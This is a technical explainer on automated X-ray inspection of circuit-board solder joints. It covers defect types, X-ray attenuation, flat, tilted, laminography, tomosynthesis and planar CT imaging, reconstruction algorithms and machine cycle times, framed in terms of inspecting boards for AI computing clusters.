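# Automated X-ray inspection of circuit boards: speed, cost, false calls and what they imply for imaging a whole AI cluster

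## Hidden solder joints and the machines that check them

In automated X-ray inspection (AXI), a machine takes X-ray images of an assembled circuit board, and software checks each solder joint in them for defects. Electronics factories use AXI mainly for joints that cameras cannot see, especially those underneath large chips. Factories care about how many seconds the machine takes per board, how often it flags good joints or passes bad ones, and what it costs. The same figures determine how much work it would take to X-ray every board in a large AI computing cluster, where thousands of near-identical boards carry the chips that train and run AI models.

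### How a board comes together

A bare circuit board is a sheet of glass fibre and resin with copper wiring in and on it. The copper ends in small exposed pads where components will sit. Assembly starts at a screen printer, which presses solder paste (powdered solder mixed with flux) through a metal stencil onto the pads. A placement machine then sets the components in the wet paste. The board next travels through a reflow oven, a long tunnel where the solder melts, spreads over the metal above and below it, and hardens into joints as the board cools.

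Many packages have metal leads along their edges, where a person or a camera can see each solder joint. A ball grid array (BGA) instead has a grid of solder balls on its underside, which melt and fuse to matching copper pads on the board. The package then covers the joints. A camera at a low angle may see the outermost row, but not the rows behind it.

Designers accept this because a BGA fits many hundreds of connections into a small area and keeps the electrical paths short, as Nicholson, Mitchard and colleagues explain in *Development of an In-Line X-Ray System for Automated Inspection of Defects* (2006). Apart from the hidden joints, the drawback is that a single bad ball means replacing the whole package.

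Hidden solder joints can have several kinds of defect. A bridge is solder that has run between neighbouring balls and shorts them. An open is a joint where the ball and pad do not connect. Insufficient solder leaves a thin, weak joint that may still conduct well. A void is a gas pocket inside the joint, often from flux that boiled and could not escape. In a head-in-pillow defect, the ball rests on the solder below it without fusing, typically because the package warped in the oven and lifted the ball off the molten solder.

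Some voids are acceptable. Nicholson and colleagues suggested, as a starting point for their software, accepting voids smaller than 10% of the smallest ball measurement. They also noted that voids typically become more common when a factory switches to lead-free solder.

### Why solder stands out in an X-ray

An X-ray beam weakens as it passes through matter. For a beam of a single energy the rule is

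I = I₀ exp(−μt)

where I₀ is the intensity going in, I the intensity coming out, t the thickness of the material and μ its attenuation coefficient, which depends on the material and on the energy of the X-rays. Physicists usually tabulate μ divided by density. The US standards institute NIST publishes that figure for every element from hydrogen to uranium. (A real X-ray tube emits a spread of energies, so the formula with one fixed μ is an approximation.)

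At the energies these machines use, μ rises steeply with atomic number. Lead-free solder is nearly all tin, which has an atomic number of 50 and a density of 7.31 grams per cubic centimetre, according to KEK's *Atomic and nuclear properties of materials*. The glass fibre in the board is made of much lighter elements. The Particle Data Group's *Atomic and nuclear properties of E-Glass* lists it as about half oxygen (atomic number 8) and a quarter silicon (14) by weight, with some calcium and aluminium. The resin is lighter still. Copper falls between the tin and the glass, but the copper layers are thin. The solder therefore appears dark and the board around it pale. Some displays reverse the greys, but this doesn't affect the measurement.

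The exponential formula also makes it possible to measure the solder in a joint. Suppose a ball lets through 10% of the beam along its centre, which means μt is about 2.3. If a void takes up a fifth of that path, μt drops to about 1.84 and nearly 16% gets through, so the void appears as a spot about 60% brighter than the solder around it. Solving the formula for thickness gives t = ln(I₀/I)/μ, which converts a pixel's grey level into an estimate of how much solder lies along that line. Software can use this estimate to recognise a starved joint even when its outline looks normal.

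When the beam crosses several materials, their μt values add up and the detector records only the total, so a capacitor on the far side of the board darkens the same pixels as the ball above it. Head-in-pillow defects are also hard to detect from straight above, because a ball resting on its solder puts almost as much tin in the beam as a ball that has fused with it. Some machines therefore combine views from several angles to isolate a single layer.

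### One board through the machine

The board arrives on a conveyor and enters a lead-lined cabinet, which must keep the X-rays inside while boards move in and out. Nicholson and colleagues considered motorised trap doors for their prototype but rejected them because switching the source off at every opening would have slowed the machine. They planned shielded tunnels up to a metre long on either side, with openings about 30 mm high, so that the source could stay on. The low openings limit how tall the parts on a board can be.

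Next the machine locates the board precisely. A camera finds reference marks printed on it, and the software shifts and rotates the board's design file to match them, which gives the position of every joint.

Machines that image one layer at a time also have to measure warp, because boards are rarely flat. The 5DX, a widely used machine from Hewlett-Packard and later Agilent, mapped the board's surface with a laser before imaging. The layer it could show sharply was only about 0.08 mm deep, so a bow of 0.1 mm was enough to move a joint out of focus.

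The machine then images the board one field of view at a time. The closer the board sits to the X-ray source, the larger each ball appears and the fewer balls fit in the picture. Nicholson and colleagues X-rayed a 180-ball BGA at distances from 100 mm down to 10 mm. Solder bridges were visible at 100 mm, and voids were visible at 10 mm. Their detection software needed the board within 20 mm of the source to work reliably. A factory that checks only for bridges can therefore take fewer pictures than one that needs to find every void.

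Software turns the pictures into measurements. In the same prototype, it first filtered out noise and separated the balls from the background, using a brightness cut-off that it recalculated across the image because the background varied. It split balls whose shadows touched, then measured each one's area, height, width and angle and the curvature and roughness of its outline. It compared each ball with a model built from well-soldered ones and marked it green, yellow or red. The program reliably caught joints that the team had deliberately soldered badly, but the team had not yet tried it on a large set of faults from real production, which is a harder test.

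Production machines work on the same principle, with an upper or lower limit for each measurement. Choosing these limits is difficult. *Continuous Improvement Strategies for Automated X-ray Inspection*, a 2002 conference paper by Mendez, Shirley and Verma from two contract manufacturers and a machine maker, describes one range of values for good joints and another for bad joints. Where the ranges overlap, any limit will reject some good joints or pass some bad ones.

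If every joint falls within its limits, the board moves on. Otherwise, images of the suspect joints go to a review station, where an operator decides whether the fault is real. On some newer machines, software makes part of that decision. The Texas Instruments note *Automatic X-Ray Inspection (AXI)* (2014) advises confirming a flagged defect by eye or with a 2D X-ray before reworking the joint.

The operator sees only the flagged joints, because checking every joint on a large board would be impractical. One board in the data of Mendez and colleagues measured 17 by 19 inches and had 20,744 joints. At one second per joint, a person would need almost six hours to check it.

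### Where X-ray fits among the other tests

Most factories combine AXI with at least one of three other methods. Automated optical inspection (AOI) examines the board with cameras. In-circuit test presses spring-loaded pins against contact points on the board and takes electrical measurements. Functional test powers the board up and runs it.

| Method | Finds | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| AOI | Missing, skewed or wrong parts; bad joints in plain view | Anything underneath a package |
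| AXI | Bridges, voids, missing balls and too little solder, hidden or not | Dead chips, wrong electrical values, breaks too fine to change the image |
| In-circuit test | Shorts, opens, wrong resistance or capacitance | Weak joints that still conduct; connections the pins cannot reach |
| Functional test | Boards that do not work as designed | Weak joints that still conduct; often the location of the fault |

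The most important defect for AXI is the weak joint that still conducts. Mendez and colleagues point out that electrical tests generally cannot detect insufficient solder or poor wetting, because the circuit is not open. The board passes, ships, and may fail months later, after heating and cooling have cracked the joint. A perfect X-ray image, however, is no evidence that the chip above the joints works. The methods all detect shorts and many opens, but each also detects faults that the others miss.

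In-circuit test normally needs a custom fixture of pins for each board design, whereas AXI needs only a new program. That makes AXI attractive for new products and short runs. Texas Instruments calls three-dimensional AXI the best method available in production for BGA solder defects.

### Every board, or only a sample

A factory can put an X-ray machine in one of three places. An inline machine is part of the production line, and every board passes through it on the conveyor. An at-line machine stands beside the line, and staff carry some or all of the boards to it. An offline machine sits in a laboratory or repair area and handles samples and boards that have already failed another check.

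Sampling is good at catching a process that has drifted. If the oven runs at the wrong temperature, every board is affected, and the next sample will probably show it. Sampling usually misses isolated faults, because a factory that X-rays one board in fifty has a 2% chance of picking the one board with a stray solder bridge.

Speed is the main reason so many factories settled for inspecting samples. A line's takt time is the interval at which it must finish each board to stay on schedule. If takt is 30 seconds and the X-ray machine needs two minutes, the factory can buy four machines, slow the line to a quarter of its speed, or inspect one board in four. In 2006 Nicholson and colleagues found that many board makers owned offline X-ray equipment for tracing faults but were reluctant to put it in the line because they feared a bottleneck. The researchers' target line allowed less than 30 seconds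 to inspect a BGA.

A factory could X-ray boards in volume with slow machines if it bought enough of them. Mendez and colleagues had already reported on more than 225,000 boards X-rayed over six months at one contract manufacturer, which ran several machines. Makers now sell inline inspection as standard. ViTrox, a Malaysian manufacturer, advertises that its 3D machines can check hidden joints within the line's cycle time, but whether they can depends heavily on the board.

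A board is easiest to X-ray just after it leaves the soldering oven, before heat sinks and some connectors are added. Mendez and colleagues warn that these parts can make a board too tall for the machine, or clutter the image so much that a joint becomes unreadable.

### Why demand has grown

Nick Fieldhouse, who manages inspection products at the equipment maker Omron, told SMT007 Magazine (2025) that demand for X-ray inspection had been rising for years, largely because the brands that commission boards want every board inspected and because designs use more BGAs. Boards for AI servers have added to the demand. Fieldhouse said they force many contract manufacturers to replace older 2D and 2.5D machines, which use flat or oblique views, with 3D systems that can image through thick boards and heat sinks.

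Some of the buying has causes other than AI. Allen Phung of Koh Young America, another equipment maker, told Johnson (2025), in *What's Driving the Market in Inspection Equipment*, that tariffs are bringing production back to the United States, new factories need machines, and a lot of old equipment is due for replacement. Fieldhouse and Phung both sell inspection machines, so their accounts are better evidence of what customers ask for than of what customers need.

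ViTrox's revenue in the first quarter of 2026 was 89.2% higher than a year earlier, and the company credited demand for board inspection and for its chip-inspection machines, according to The Star's *ViTrox posts strong 1Q results, sees continued momentum in 2026* (2026). The increase is somewhat inflated because early 2025 was weak. An analyst firm quoted in The Star's *AI surge fuels ViTrox Corp’s growth trajectory* (2026) said AI accounted for half of the company's orders. Neither figure measures X-ray demand alone, because ViTrox's board-inspection business also includes optical machines.

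Demand from AI hardware was still strong in the autumn. Wang and Chen (2026) reported in *ViTrox rides AI demand, expands Taiwan push as Malaysia semiconductor base grows* that ViTrox returned to Taiwan's main chip-industry trade show in September after several years away. ASMPT said in its third-quarter results (2026) that strong demand for AI server boards had lifted its surface-mount division, which sells the equipment that assembles boards before inspection.

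## Flat, oblique and three-dimensional X-ray images

X-ray machines for circuit boards differ mainly in the angles at which the beam crosses a joint. A 2D machine takes one picture from straight above. A 2.5D machine adds pictures from an angle, and a 3D machine combines many angled pictures into images of separate layers.

The choice of image type matters most on double-sided boards. Designers often put small capacitors on the underside of a board, directly beneath a large BGA, to keep the wiring between them short. Suppose the BGA's solder balls are 0.6 mm across and 1 mm apart from centre to centre, and the capacitors' solder lies 2.5 mm below the middle of the balls. The factory wants to know whether each ball contains voids and whether it has fused to its pad.

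### 2D: one picture from above

In a 2D machine the source, the board and the detector line up vertically. The beam spreads out from a small spot, so every shadow is larger than the object that casts it. The magnification is

M = source-to-detector distance / source-to-object distance

With the balls 60 mm from the source and the detector 300 mm from it, the magnification M is 5, and a 0.6 mm ball casts a 3 mm shadow. Moving the board so that the balls are 30 mm from the source doubles M but halves the length and width of board that each picture covers, so the machine needs four times as many pictures.

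Raising the magnification stops helping once the size of the X-ray source blurs the shadow. The X-rays come from a spot of finite width, so every edge has a soft border, or penumbra. Measured on the board, this border is f(M − 1)/M wide, where f is the width of the spot and M is the magnification. Rooks, Benhabib and Smith (1995), in *Development of an Inspection Process for Ball-Grid-Array Technology*, used a machine with a 16 µm spot. Raising its magnification from 9.5 to 19 cut the pixel size from 20 to 10 µm on the board, but the calculated blur is about 15 µm at both magnifications.

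On the double-sided board, a capacitor's shadow can hide a void in the ball above it. If the void removes 0.12 mm of solder from the ball and a capacitor joint adds 0.12 mm underneath, the two cancel and the ball looks sound. The capacitors are slightly farther from the source, at 62.5 mm, so their magnification is 4.8. A ball and the joint directly beneath it cast coinciding shadows at the centre of the picture, but 10 mm off centre their shadows are 2 mm apart on the detector. That is 0.4 mm on the board, less than the width of a ball, so the shadows still overlap.

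Rohit Patnaik of Digix Scientific, a maker of inspection software, said in Electronic Design's *3-D X-Ray Inspection Looks Into the Void* (2009) that automated 2D machines work best on single-sided boards made in large numbers with few variants. Nordson's *AXI X Series* offers a partial remedy for double-sided boards, a mode that removes the background by comparing the board with a known good sample. Any such subtraction relies on the underside parts having the same position and amount of solder on every board.

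The view from above also hides open joints. In *Development of High Speed Oblique X-ray CT System for Printed Circuit Board* (2007), Teramoto, Murakoshi and colleagues could not identify a BGA's defective joints from a 2D image.

### 2.5D: tilted views

A 2.5D machine usually moves the detector to one side, so the rays it records have crossed the board at a slant. The Nordson machine allows angles of up to 30° from vertical. Tilting the board also works, but gives somewhat less magnification because a tilted board cannot sit as close to the source.

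A slanted view helps with head-in-pillow because it shows the joint's profile. From the side, a fused joint has one continuous outline, while a head-in-pillow joint often has a notch where the round ball meets a separate mound of solder. If the ball has settled into the mound with only a film of oxide between them, there may be no notch.

A 30° tilt moves the capacitors' shadows by 2.5 mm × tan 30°, or about 1.4 mm, relative to the balls. With balls every millimetre, a capacitor that hid one ball now hides part of another. Its shadow can leave the array completely only if the capacitor is near the edge of the package. Beyond about 53°, neighbouring balls in a row also start to overlap in the image.

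An experienced operator can often tell which side of the board a shadow comes from by comparing several tilted views, because shadows from the two sides shift by different amounts. Each image is still a sum of everything in the beam, however. 3D methods use the same shifts to separate the layers.

Not all makers use these names the same way. ZEISS's *XRM vs 2.5D Laminography Techniques*, for instance, applies "2.5D" to a method that other makers sell as 3D. The number of views and their angle are therefore a better guide to a machine than its label.

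### Laminography

Laminography separates layers by moving the source and detector during the exposure. In the machine that Rooks and colleagues used, an electron beam swept round a ring on a tungsten target ten times a second, moving the X-ray source in a circle. A detector turned in step on the opposite side. The rays crossed the board at 28° from vertical at the lower magnification.

Points in one horizontal plane cast their shadows on the same part of the detector throughout the turn, so they stay sharp. The shadow of any point above or below that plane moves in a circle and blurs into a ring.

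On the double-sided board, with the ball layer in focus, each capacitor joint smears into a ring with a radius of 2.5 mm × tan 28°, or 1.3 mm. A joint 0.5 mm wide darkens any point on the ring for only about 6% of the turn. Its outline disappears, but its shadow remains as haze, and the haze from dozens of capacitors adds up to an uneven grey background. Rooks and colleagues subtracted the local background around each joint before measuring it. Semiconductor Digest's *2-D or 3-D X-ray Changing board topologies cloud the issue* attributes some missed opens to the loss of contrast from such haze.

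The balls cause a worse artefact. A point directly beneath a ball stays in its shadow all the way round the circle unless the point is low enough for the slanted rays to pass under the ball. At 28°, the point must be a little over one ball radius below the ball's surface, and the pad is much closer than that. This minimum depth agrees with a NIST measurement that Rooks and colleagues cite.

As a result, an open joint still showed a dark disc at the pad, about 78% as wide as that of a good joint. The team told open joints from good ones by the solder at the rim of the pad, where open joints measured up to 30% lower. Joints with too little solder were harder to tell from good ones, at 85 to 94% of the normal width. The balls in that study were 90% lead, which blocks X-rays more strongly than the tin in lead-free balls, so the smear should be fainter on a modern board, though it covers the same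 area.

Laminography needs little computing because the movement produces the blurring. However, each layer needs its own scan (SMT007 Magazine, *Introduction to Inline AXI Technology*, 2014). Rooks and colleagues needed three layers to check a BGA fully: one at the pads, one through the middle of the balls and one at the package. Agilent had discontinued its laminography machine, the 5DX, by the end of 2009.

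### Tomosynthesis

Tomosynthesis records the angled views as separate pictures and combines them afterwards, so one set of views can produce any layer. It started in medicine. In the 1930s, the Dutch neuroradiologist Bernard Ziedses des Plantes took four films from different positions and slid them over one another on a viewing screen to bring successive depths into focus (Goodsitt and Maidment, 2025, *Evolution of tomosynthesis*). Software now does the sliding, in a procedure called shift-and-add.

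A small example shows how a shift gives a height. Keep the detector 300 mm from the source and move the source 10 mm sideways between two pictures. Each shadow moves the other way by

shift = 10 mm × (M − 1)

The balls are magnified 5 times, so their shadows move 40 mm. The capacitors' solder is magnified 4.8 times, so its shadows move 38 mm. The reverse calculation gives an object's distance from the source. If a shadow moves 38 mm, the magnification is 38/10 + 1 = 4.8, and the object is 300/4.8 = 62.5 mm from the source. That is 2.5 mm beyond the balls, on the underside of the board.

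To display the ball layer, the software slides the second picture back by 40 mm and adds it to the first. The two images of each ball line up and reinforce each other, while each capacitor appears twice, 2 mm apart and at half strength. Sliding the picture by 38 mm instead lines up the capacitors and makes each ball appear twice.

Wider angles make the calculated height less sensitive to errors in measuring the shift. In this example, if the detector's pixels are 0.05 mm wide, an error of one pixel in the shift changes the calculated height by 0.06 mm. With the source moved 30 mm instead of 10 mm, the same error changes it by only 0.02 mm.

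More views make the layers cleaner because each ghost is fainter. With nine views from different directions, a capacitor leaves up to nine ghosts in the ball layer, each at a ninth of full strength. Sarkar, Shi and colleagues (2009), in *The effect of a limited number of projections and reconstruction algorithms*, measured this with a radiotherapy machine, using between 2 and 41 views over a 40° arc. Two views left a distinct double image of each out-of-plane object. The ghosts faded with more views, but improved little beyond 11. That number applies to their beam and test objects, and a dense BGA may need more. *A Feasibility Study of Using X-Ray Computer Tomography for Ball Grid Array* also found that more views generally improved the reconstructed image.

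In a simulation by Sarkar and colleagues, a sphere came out egg-shaped, with about twice its true volume, because no view came from the side. Adding views within the same arc did not bring the volume down to the true value. Solder balls are nearly spherical, so their height in a tomosynthesis image is less reliable than their width.

Sources disagree about whether tomosynthesis can handle a crowded underside. SMT007 Magazine recommended 3D inspection for double-sided boards and called tomosynthesis the dominant method in live production. Omron was more cautious about its VT-X machine, which had tomosynthesis and CT modes. According to Electronic Design, the datasheet advised using the fast tomosynthesis mode only where the other side of the board had no parts. The number of views may explain much of the difference, because a machine that takes more views can suppress more of the underside.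 Electronic Design put the minimum for circuit boards at nine or fewer.

### Planar CT

Planar CT, often called computed laminography or oblique CT, takes its views from a full circle of directions, all at the same tilt. In the machine that Teramoto and colleagues built, the source stays still and emits a beam 130° wide. The detector circles to one side of it, and a table moves the board round a smaller circle in step, so the same joint stays in the centre of every picture. The radius of the board's circle is the source-to-board distance times the tangent of the tilt, or about 35 mm for a board 60 mm away at 30°. The board stays flat and can sit close to the source however wide it is.

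The usual way to turn the pictures into layers is filtered back projection, which has three steps:

1. The software compares each picture with one taken without a board and takes the logarithm, which gives the total μt along every ray.
2. It filters the pictures to sharpen their edges, because the next step blurs them.
3. It spreads each picture back through a block of virtual space, along the paths the rays took, and adds up the results. Values build up where the solder actually was.

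Teramoto and colleagues used 32 views to produce 64 layers, with a resolution of 5 µm in the plane of the board and 10 µm in depth. The defective balls that they could not identify in 2D images now had unclear outlines in the layer next to the board. One ball in the outer row was also visible under a microscope, and both the photograph and the X-ray slice showed unmelted solder. The paper gives examples but no error rate. Two of the team worked for Nagoya Electric Works, which developed the machine.

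Some makers promise more. According to EPP Europe's *2D and 3D automated X-ray inspection systems*, Saki's planar CT machine takes 100 slices through a board, separates top from bottom "perfectly" and measures head-in-pillow defects. Perfect separation is unlikely because each view records how density varies across the beam but not along it. When every view has the same tilt, some of the variation from top to bottom appears in none of them. This gap, called the missing cone, contains half of all the directions in which density can vary for a 30° tilt, and 18% for a 55° tilt. The missing directions are those close to vertical, which define flat horizontal boundaries such as the gap between a ball and its pad.

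Adding views closes the gaps between neighbouring angles, but only a steeper tilt shrinks the cone. That is a good reason to want a machine like the one in GÖPEL electronic's *Inline X-ray inspection*, which offers tilts of up to 55°. However, a steep tilt also lengthens the path through the board and makes neighbouring balls overlap more.

Reconstructed images can be badly flawed even with many views. Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026, *LaminoDiff*) scanned real boards from 360 directions at a 30° tilt. The standard reconstruction of a BGA had ring artefacts and an uneven background, and it did not clearly separate neighbouring solder balls. In a multilayer board, features from one layer wrongly appeared in the next.

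The reconstruction filter may be a cause as well as the tilt. Wang, Yu and Liu (2026) argue in *PSF-Informed Reconstruction* that the standard filter, which ordinary CT applies along single rows of the detector, is poorly suited to tilted cone-shaped beams. They replaced it with a two-dimensional filter, which gave sharper edges and fewer superimposed features on two sets of real scans.

Liu and colleagues instead trained a neural network to clean up the layers. On a simulated board, it got 99.3% of the pixels in the conductor layout right, against 83.9% for the standard method. The real scans also looked cleaner, but the team had no reference for checking every detail. Another network in the same comparison added gaps and textures that weren't there. In a factory, an invented gap would cause a false call, and invented solder could let a bad joint pass inspection.

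### Algebraic reconstruction

Algebraic reconstruction replaces back projection with a very large set of simultaneous equations. The software divides the board into small cubes, each with an unknown μt. Every detector pixel supplies one equation, because the cubes along its ray must add up to its reading. The software starts from a guess, works out what the readings would have been, spreads the errors back along the rays and repeats:

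x_new = x_old + λN⁻¹Aᵀ(y − A·x_old)

x is the list of cube values, y is the list of readings, and A gives the distance each ray travels through each cube. Multiplying by Aᵀ distributes the errors back along the same rays, N scales them, and λ sets the size of the correction.

An example with two cubes shows the method. One cube contains part of a ball and has a true value of 2.3, and the other contains a capacitor joint and has a true value of 0.5. A vertical ray crosses both cubes and gives a reading of 2.8. A tilted ray crosses only the ball cube and gives a reading of 2.3. Both estimates start at zero, with λ set to 1. The vertical reading raises each estimate to 1.4, and the tilted reading then raises the ball estimate to 2.3. The two estimates now add up to 3.7, which is 0.9 more than the vertical reading, so each drops by 0.45 and the capacitor joint estimate becomes 0.95. The tilted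 reading returns the ball estimate to 2.3. Further rounds lower the capacitor joint estimate to 0.73, then 0.61, and closer to 0.5 after that.

A real scan has far more unknowns, such as the 268 million cubes in Teramoto and colleagues' 64-layer block. But the algebraic method works with almost any arrangement of views and can use outside knowledge, such as the board's design file. Fuh, Wong and colleagues, in *3D Reconstruction with X-Ray Images*, applied both this method and filtered back projection to solder balls.

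The main obstacle to iterative reconstruction is computing time. On a 2009 computer, Sarkar and colleagues needed 106 minutes to run five iterations on 11 views, while filtered back projection took less than one minute. Hardware is much better now, but Wang and colleagues still consider iterative methods too slow for routine use and say they need too much memory.

### Why full CT does not suit a large board

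Full CT would fill in the missing cone, because the object rotates about a vertical axis in a horizontal beam and rays cross it from every side. A circuit board would have to stand on edge as it rotates, which causes two problems.

A board 400 mm wide needs room to turn, so its centre must be at least 200 mm from the source, whereas in planar CT it could be 20 mm away. Keeping a magnification of 10 would then mean moving the detector from 200 mm to 2 metres from the source, where the beam is a hundred times weaker. Dreier and Hållstedt, writing for the X-ray source maker Excillum, say laboratories often cut samples down before scanning because of this loss of magnification and intensity.

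The views that would fill the missing cone also require the beam to pass through the board lengthwise. If one solder ball lets through 10% of the beam, ten in a row let through one part in ten billion, so these views are nearly black.

| Mode | Resolves | Misses or distorts | Relative speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2D | Bridges, missing balls, and voids where nothing overlaps | Which side a feature is on; many opens | Fastest: one picture per field of view |
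| 2.5D | The profile of a joint, including some head-in-pillow | Separate layers; other parts still overlap | One picture per angle |
| Laminography | One sharp layer at a time | Haze from other layers; balls smear into the pad layer | One scan per layer |
| Tomosynthesis | Any layer from one set of views | Ghosts of other layers; stretched heights | Slower than 2D: often about nine views |
| Planar CT | Cleaner layers, vertical slices and the shape of each ball | Flat horizontal boundaries; some leakage between layers | Usually slower than tomosynthesis: dozens to hundreds of views |
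| Full CT | Similar detail in all directions on a small sample | Large boards, unless someone cuts them up | Slowest: minutes to tens of minutes |

The ratio of 2D to 3D inspection speed depends on the hardware. Electronic Design listed a YESTech machine that covered 4 to 5 square inches a second in 2D and 0.5 in 3D. A GÖPEL machine with a nine-part detector covered 6.2 square inches a second in both.

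Machines can also mix modes on one board, using 2D where nothing overlaps and slower modes for crowded areas. Quality Magazine's *X-ray inspection* describes Omron's machine doing this with tomosynthesis and CT.

### NASA's comparison

Much of the evidence so far comes from people who build or sell these machines. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which needs reliable solder joints for spacecraft, ran its own comparisons. In *Comparison of X-ray Inspection Systems for BGA/CCGA Quality Assurance and Crack Detection*, Ghaffarian and Mih (2004) tested four systems on BGAs and column grid arrays that had been repeatedly heated and cooled. Column grid arrays stand on small solder columns instead of balls.

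Straight-down 2D images showed no cracks in the columns' joints, although a microscope showed damage in the outer row. A system with a tilting detector showed faint zigzag lines that may have been cracks. A system that reconstructed layers clearly separated the top and bottom joints of double-sided boards, but its resolution was too low to show cracks. The fourth system, a custom-built CT scanner, had trouble producing 3D images, partly because other columns blocked the beam.

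Ghaffarian (2012), in *3D X-ray CT for BGA/CGA Workmanship Defect Detection*, tested a machine that could do both 2D X-ray imaging and full CT. One sample was a package with 1,752 columns. Someone had to cut the board about half an inch from the package to mount it for rotation. The CT slices showed that the columns had tilted, but they had much lower magnification than the 2D images and did not reveal the damage to the joints. On a stack of four memory packages, a microscope clearly showed leads that had separated from their solder, but neither 2D imaging nor CT showed the separation.

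These tests were hard because the columns were mostly lead, the column packages were ceramic, and fatigue cracks are finer than most assembly defects. The 2012 scanner used full CT, so its low magnification is not evidence against planar CT. The results show that a 3D image with too little magnification can miss damage that a sharper flat image would show.

Ghaffarian and Mih also point to a limit on detail that affects every mode. They cite a study in which cracks about 5 µm wide in copper tracks appeared in neither 2D nor 3D images, and which concluded that details below 10 µm were not trustworthy. Teramoto and colleagues saw cracks 10 to 20 µm wide in a resistor's solder, using 180 views and twice the magnification of their BGA scan. Newer laboratory equipment resolves finer detail. Dreier and Hållstedt used it to find voids inside solder bumps only 20 µm across in a stack of memory chips,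 although the missing cone still left artefacts in the vertical slices.

On the double-sided board, planar CT can therefore remove most of the capacitors' shadow and show voids in the balls. It can find a head-in-pillow joint if the ball has kept a distinct shape or the gap is wide enough. Where the two surfaces touch, the oxide film between them is far too thin for any of these machines to resolve.

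## Cycle time per board

A 3D scan takes many views of the same joints, and each view adds time. Factories distinguish cycle time, takt time and throughput to compare the time a machine needs with the time the production line allows.

Cycle time is the number of seconds the machine needs per board. It depends on the machine, the board and how thoroughly the program checks it. SAE International's *Automated X-Ray Inspection* (2021) explains that takt time depends on customer demand. A factory calculates takt time by dividing its working time by the number of boards it has to deliver in that time. A line that runs 22 hours a day and must deliver 2,000 boards a day has a takt time of about 40 seconds. Throughput is the number of boards the machine finishes in a period such as an hour or a month, including any time it is stopped.

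Stoppages reduce throughput. Zhao, Yu and colleagues, in *Improving SMT Yield with AOI and AXI Test Results Analysis*, described X-ray inspection at a Flextronics factory in Shanghai in 2007. They assumed that a machine was available 22 hours a day, 28 days a month, and that calibration, shift changes and other pauses left 85% of those hours for inspection, which is 524 hours a month. One of their boards initially took 226 seconds to inspect, so a machine could inspect about 8,300 a month, compared with about 9,800 without the pauses.

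When cycle time exceeds takt time, boards pile up in front of the machine. At Flextronics the queue delayed both deliveries and inspection results. By the time the X-ray machine found a printing or placement fault, the line had made more boards with the same fault.

### Adding up the seconds

For a machine that images one field of view at a time,

cycle time = handling + alignment + N × (acquisition + movement) + computation

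N is the number of fields of view that contain joints to check. The last term includes only computation that the machine cannot do while imaging another field or board.

GÖPEL electronic's *Automatic X-Ray Inspection with X Line · 3D* gives a handling time, meaning the time to move a board in and out, of less than 4 seconds. Viscom, another German maker, gives the same figure for its X7056-II. Both machines can hold three boards at once. In GÖPEL's, one board loads while a second is being X-rayed and the software finishes its work on a third. If these steps took 4, 20 and 10 seconds, each board would spend at least 34 seconds in the machine, but a finished board could come out about every 20 seconds, rather than every 34 as in a machine that did the steps one after another.

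ViTrox sells a dual-lane version of its machine that loads and scans two boards together, and advertises up to 45 to 50% more throughput. If the gain comes mainly from saving handling time, it will be that large only for boards with short imaging times. Doing all the handling during imaging would raise throughput by 50% for a board that needs 10 seconds of handling and 20 of imaging, but by only 11% if imaging took 90 seconds.

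Image acquisition and movement usually take up most of the cycle time. In EPP Europe's *What are AXI systems capable of in 2022?*, Andreas Türk, GÖPEL's product manager for X-ray inspection, gave a rule of thumb of about 3 to 5 seconds for a 3D field made from eight oblique images, on a flat-panel machine that stops for each image. Türk added that the stopping and starting take significantly longer than the exposures. At the time, GÖPEL was promoting line detectors, which record while moving, as the faster alternative. It has since launched a flat-panel machine that also records in motion.

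The detector in that new machine, the Multi Line AXI, has 6.7 million pixels. If each pixel covers 8 µm of the board, one field covers 4.3 cm², and a board of 160 × 240 mm needs at least 90 fields. If each pixel covers 16 µm, one field covers 17 cm², and the minimum is 23 fields. Halving the pixel size therefore roughly quadruples N, just as doubling the magnification does. The ratio is seldom exactly four because fields overlap and some extend past the edge of the board.

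GÖPEL electronic (2026) reports CT imaging at 8 µm in less than 2 seconds. This is almost certainly the time for one field, since no other machine comes close to imaging a whole board that fast. At 2 seconds per field, the example board would take 3 minutes at 8 µm and about 46 seconds at 16 µm, plus handling and alignment.

The same rule holds for cameras. According to Circuits Assembly, an optical solder paste inspection machine from the Taiwanese maker TRI covers 171 cm² per second with 14 µm pixels and 87 cm² per second with 10 µm pixels. The speeds differ by a factor of 1.97, and the pixel areas by a factor of 1.96.

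Imaging finer detail with X-rays can take longer than the square rule suggests. To keep edges sharp at high magnification, the machine needs a smaller X-ray spot. A smaller spot overheats at lower power, so it has to emit fewer X-rays and each exposure has to be longer. GÖPEL electronic's source adjusts the spot to the smallest size that the chosen power allows.

Tall parts can rule out fine resolution, which requires the board to sit close to the X-ray source. ViTrox's *V810i S2 Series* lists 50 mm of clearance above the board at 19 µm, 31 mm at 15 µm and 13 mm at 11 µm, so a board with a 30 mm heat sink could not use the 11 µm setting.

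### How Omron halved its time

Shichiro, in *Development of super high-speed CT X-ray automatic inspection system*, describes how Omron made its planar CT machines fast enough for a production line. (Shichiro, an engineer at the company, uses "takt time" for the seconds the machine itself needs, which is cycle time in the sense used here.)

The older machine, the VT-X700, took about 70 seconds to inspect one customer's automotive board, but the production line allowed only 37 seconds. Many customers therefore used the machine to inspect samples away from the line, or to check only the most important parts.

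The VT-X700 stopped at every angle to take a picture. Stopping kept the pictures sharp, but it shook the moving parts so hard that Omron had to fix the X-ray source in place. The detector and the stage holding the board moved instead, and the detector had to travel around a large circle.

In the VT-X750, released in 2017, the source and detector move in circles at a constant speed while the detector takes images. Because steady motion causes less vibration, Omron could let the source move and keep the heavy stage still. Omron also reduced the radius of the circles to about 60% of its former value, which shortened each turn further.

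Taking pictures while the source and detector are moving blurs them. The machine records when each picture starts, and the reconstruction software uses the positions of the source and detector at that moment to reduce the blur. Omron also added a graphics processor so that the computation could keep up with the imaging. The source and detector still have to follow their circles accurately. In a later version, better motor control reduced the deviation from these circles by up to about 4 µm, and the smallest available pixel size fell from 6 to 3 µm.

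With Omron's standard settings for double-sided boards, the time per field fell from 7.7 to 3.2 seconds. The time for the automotive board fell from about 70 seconds to 35.

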